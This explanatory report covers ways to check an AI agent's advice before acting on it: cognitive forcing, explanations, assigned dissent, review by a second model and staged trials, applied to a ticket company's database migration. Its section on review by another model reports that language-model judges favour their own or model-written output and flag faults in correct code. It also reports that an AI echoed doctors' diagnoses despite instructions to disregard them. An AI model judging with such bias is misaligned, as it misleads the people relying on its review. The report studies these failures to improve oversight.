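Designers of AI tools can require people to think before they accept an answer, a method called cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three versions. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

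People in the forcing groups followed the AI 48% of the time when it was wrong about which ingredient to remove, compared with 64% for those who saw everything at once. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the result doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. The fall from 30% to 26% on the stricter measure, which also counted the replacement, was not significant.

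Forcing did not improve the overall results either. People in the forcing groups removed the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% in the other groups. They did much better when the AI was wrong (27% against 8%). But the AI was right in three-quarters of the cases, and the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy in those cases from about 72% to 67%, apparently because it made people reject some good suggestions too.

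In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. Doctors in the other group wrote down their own answers, gave them to the AI along with the case, and could then revise them.

Doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who answered first did 8.9% worse. They also took about a minute longer per case, although that difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

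The AI alone scored about 87%, so doctors who kept their own opinion often had the worse one. The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it appeared. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's first diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, even though its instructions were to disregard them, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first.

The head of engineering should therefore write down a preference before reading the agent's proposal, but keep it out of the agent's instructions. This offers limited protection. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study had judged every image weeks before seeing the AI's estimate, and they still moved about halfway towards it, whether that made their answer better or worse.

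Reviewers of this research disagree about how reliable forcing is. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods with a positive influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

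Making people pause over an AI's advice may work better when they already trust the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that such pauses improved people's decisions when their trust was high. When their trust was low, showing an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds did not stop them from rejecting good advice.

### Explanations, warnings and training

An explanation helps if it makes the advice easier to check, but otherwise it may only make it more convincing. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that explanations can make people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong.

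*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments that fit this account. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The researchers gave them suggested solutions with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. Partial explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced this further. Anyone can check a path by adding up the distances, but the head of engineering has no similar way to check whether the ticket company should split its program, even if the agent writes several more pages of reasons. The agent would be more useful if it linked each claim to a line in a bill, a contract clause or a test that an engineer can repeat.

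An agent can also state its doubts. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's answer when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". This reduces misplaced trust only if the agent expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. If it hedges about everything, people will reject good advice or stop noticing the hedges. In the experiment with meals, showing the AI's confidence alongside its explanation when it was unsure made no significant difference.

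Training doesn't eliminate misplaced trust. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 AI-trained doctors. Those who got error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those who got flawed advice scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained doctors, so training may still have reduced the loss.

### Dissent and discussion

A company can ask someone to argue against the agent's proposal. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which such a devil's advocate led groups to better decisions, but notes that people often argue weakly for a view they don't hold. An AI can take this role instead. The paper cites a study in which an AI that challenged a group's conclusions on a risk-prediction task improved the group's decisions under some conditions.

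Assigned dissent can also lead people to reject good proposals. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that made recommendations with one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice, whether the AI was accurate or not. When the AI performed poorly, a third version that analysed the problem reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice.

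Rejecting good advice can cost more than accepting bad advice, because a decent agent gives good advice far more often. The rule for deciding when to check left this out. With it included, a check is worth making when

(1 − p) × d × L − p × f × G > c

f is the chance that the check leads the company to reject good advice, and G is what the company loses when it does. As before, p is the chance that the advice is right, d is the chance of catching an error, L is the loss from a wrong decision, and c is the cost of checking.

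Suppose rejecting a good migration would cost the ticket company $150,000, and its other figures stay the same. Each percentage point added to d is then worth $500, but each point added to f costs $1,350. A devil's advocate who caught 10 points more of the bad proposals and blocked 5 points more of the good ones would cost the company $1,750 on average, not counting the time spent arguing. If the company could postpone a good migration by three months instead of rejecting it, it would lose about $37,500, and each point added to f would cost only about $340. A company should therefore test a dissenter's objections before rejecting a proposal because of them.

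Discussion with colleagues may also reduce misplaced trust. It helped the managers in the Nvidia experiment, though that experiment had only one outcome. Discussion should help most when people bring different information to it. Four engineers who have read only the agent's proposal may all agree with it.

### Review by another model

The reviewing agents in the Bun migration were copies of the model that wrote the code, but they worked in separate contexts. They saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case Sumner describes, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that it released memory another component was still using.

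Sumner chose his examples, and nobody ran the same migration without reviewers for comparison. At least 19 regressions got past the reviewers and the tests. The case shows that such a review can find serious faults, but not what share it finds.

A reviewing model in a separate context does not see the writer's arguments, but it may still favour the kind of answer it would have written. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that leading models recognised and favoured their own output, and that those better at recognising it showed a stronger bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the models it tested, which handle images as well as text, favoured their own output. Nine of its 12 comparisons between different Qwen models also suggested that they favoured output from others in the family, so a second model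 from the same developer may not be an independent reviewer.

This bias is hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers every time when they are compared with a much weaker model's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models shared a preference for text written by any model, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that is the better explanation, using another company's model as the judge won't remove the bias, and any model could rate an agent's polished proposal above an engineer's rough note about the old database.

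Reviewing models can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that LLMs systematically find faults in correct code when they judge whether it meets its requirements. Telling a reviewer to assume the worst could add to this problem.

The ticket company can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. It can give another developer's model the original question and files, but not the proposal, and compare the two recommendations. It can then show that model the proposal without saying who wrote it, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming the author bias a model's judgement in both directions. An objection should count only if it comes with something an engineer can check. For example, an objection that the new database may struggle under load should point to something quick to test, such as a query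 that locks the seat table for four seconds.

None of these studies measured how often a second model catches bad architecture advice, but its review takes only minutes. Kakran and colleagues' agents completed a structured evaluation for less than 50 cents. The main expense is an engineer's time to read the results. At $150 an hour, an hour of reading pays for itself if it raises the ticket company's chance of catching a serious error by a third of a percentage point, provided it doesn't also lead the company to reject good proposals.

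### Trying the change on a small scale

Technical trials have an advantage over all these methods because their results don't depend on whether anyone found the agent convincing. The most direct trial runs the old and new systems on the same inputs and compares their behaviour. Good evidence supports using this trial for migrations. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, comparisons with the original software exposed faults in most of the attempts that had passed the audit.

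The ticket company could copy its customer database to the new supplier's product and replay last month's sales on both. Engineers would first have to disconnect the copy from the payment system so that it didn't charge anyone twice. They would then compare every seat, price and refund, and record how long each purchase took. The replay would also produce a bill, which is better evidence of the saving than the agent's estimate. The replay would not show whether eight engineers can run the new database comfortably for three years.

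Another option is to move a small part first. This tests whether a method works at all, but may not show what happens at full size. Sumner's trial on three files was sensible, but it couldn't show that dozens of agents working at once would undo each other's work.

Small trials also miss rare faults. Suppose the new database mishandles one purchase in 10,000. The company would need about 30,000 purchases for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, which would take 15 months at a concert venue with 2,000 purchases a month. If the company sells more than 400,000 tickets a month, a replay of last month's sales would almost certainly trigger the fault.

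A staged release moves real customers to the new system in steps, for example one venue, then a tenth of all venues, then the rest. Between steps, the company checks for faults and can stop. It must also be able to switch back at every step. For a database, this means writing each new sale to both the old and the new one, because switching back would otherwise lose the record of every ticket sold since the move. The engineers should practise switching back while only one venue uses the new system.

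Staged releases are sound practice, but none of the research described here compares companies that used them with companies that didn't. They also take weeks or months, and the company pays for two databases during that time.

### How the checks compare

This table ranks the checks from the best supported to the least. The times are rough estimates for the ticket company's decision.

| Check | Evidence | Time |
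|---|---|---|
| Run the old and new systems on the same inputs | Strong for finding faults in a migration, weak for whether to migrate | A day for a basic replay, weeks for a full one |
| Pay and prompt feedback | One experiment with a large effect, on puzzles | Months, because results arrive late |
| Decide before reading the advice | Several experiments; people often follow less wrong advice, but some tests found no benefit | An hour |
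| Explanations that make checking easier | Several experiments, on tasks where people could check the answer | An hour or two to follow up |
| An assigned critic | A few experiments; people reject more good advice as well as bad | Two hours |
| Discussion with peers | One experiment with one outcome | An hour for each person |
| Review by a second model | Examples from code and many tests of bias, but none of architecture advice | An hour, mostly reading |
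| A small trial or staged release | Sound practice | Two weeks to three months |
| A written decision record | Sound practice, with one mixed test of a single part | Two hours |

The checks catch different errors, so a company shouldn't simply work down the list. A replay can show that the new database returns the right refunds, but it won't reveal that the agent never considered extending the old contract. Having people decide before they see the agent's recommendation protects better against a missing option, although the evidence for this check is weaker.

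### A record for the database decision

A decision record states what the company expects from a change before the change can influence anyone's memory of it. Suppose the ticket company sells 5 million tickets a year and pays $1 million for hosting, so hosting costs 20 cents a ticket. Its record for the agent's proposal might look like this:

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Moving the customer database to the new supplier will save $150,000 a year. |
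| Baseline | Hosting would cost $850,000 a year, or 17 cents a ticket, if the company kept its database and only shut down its unused servers. |
| Assumptions | The company will stay with the new supplier for three years. Refunds will work without the old database's special feature. The new database can handle 200,000 people buying at once. The move will cost no more than $60,000. |
| Expected result | From July to September, hosting will cost no more than 14 cents a ticket. The head of finance will check this on 15 October. |
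| Sign to stop | In a replay of last year's biggest sale, fewer than 99% of payments finish within five seconds, or any refund differs from the old system's. |

The baseline changes the decision most. The company could get half of the promised 30% saving without moving, so the migration itself saves three cents a ticket, not six. Measuring the cost per ticket also prevents lower costs in a quiet summer from being mistaken for savings from the migration. A very busy summer would still make the migration look more effective than it was, because some hosting costs don't rise with sales.

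The record should show who checked each assumption and how. "Priya ran 500 old refunds on the new database" is a useful entry, but "confirmed with the agent" should worry readers. Unchecked assumptions can stay in the record if they are marked as unchecked.

The company should decide what result would make it stop before work begins. After three months, the engineers will have spent $40,000 and may be tempted to explain away a slow replay. The company should also run the replay before it signs for three years, while it can still go back.

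*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to one part of this record. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step. Some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if an important step changed or failed, some did both, and the rest clicked "Proceed".

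People who identified assumptions accepted flawed plans least often, and significantly less often than those who answered the "what if" question. But the difference between them and people who just clicked "Proceed" was not significant, and doing both exercises brought no clear benefit. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group was less likely to give accurate feedback than the group with no exercise. Participants thought the "what if" question was the more helpful exercise.

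Listing assumptions has a practical purpose, though it is not a proven remedy. An engineer can't test the refund feature if nobody has written down that the plan depends on it. The baseline, the dated forecast and the sign to stop are also sound practice, but they haven't been tested as remedies.

### With one day to decide

On Thursday morning, the ticket company has one day before its database contract renews. It has no time for a staged release or a full review by two senior engineers, but it can still check quite a lot.

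The head of engineering first asks a senior engineer who hasn't read the agent's proposal to spend half an hour writing down what the company needs from a database and which option looks best. Someone else puts the original question to a second model without mentioning anyone's preference. The company then has two opinions that the agent's proposal hasn't influenced.

They then list the assumptions that would make the migration fail if they were false, and choose the one or two that an engineer can test by evening. The refund feature and the speed of the new database are good candidates. One engineer spends the rest of the day testing them on a copy of last month's sales. This is the $3,000 check described earlier. Meanwhile, the head of engineering calls the old supplier and asks for a one-month extension. The supplier may refuse, but the call takes ten minutes, and an extension could cost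 much less than the $25,000 for another full term.

Thursday's results also help the company decide whether to pay for more time. The full review would cost $35,000, including the renewal, and was worth $30,000 when the head of engineering thought the agent's advice was 90% likely to be right. If there is a serious error, the one-day test has a 20% chance of catching it. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the advice is right rises to about 92% and the value of the full review falls to about $24,500, so the company can reasonably move without it.

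If the test instead shows that the new database can't process partial refunds, the agent may have misunderstood other things too. Suppose the head of engineering's confidence in the advice falls to 70%, but no lower because engineers might still find a way round the problem. The full review is then worth $90,000, and the company should renew the old contract on Friday to allow time for the review.
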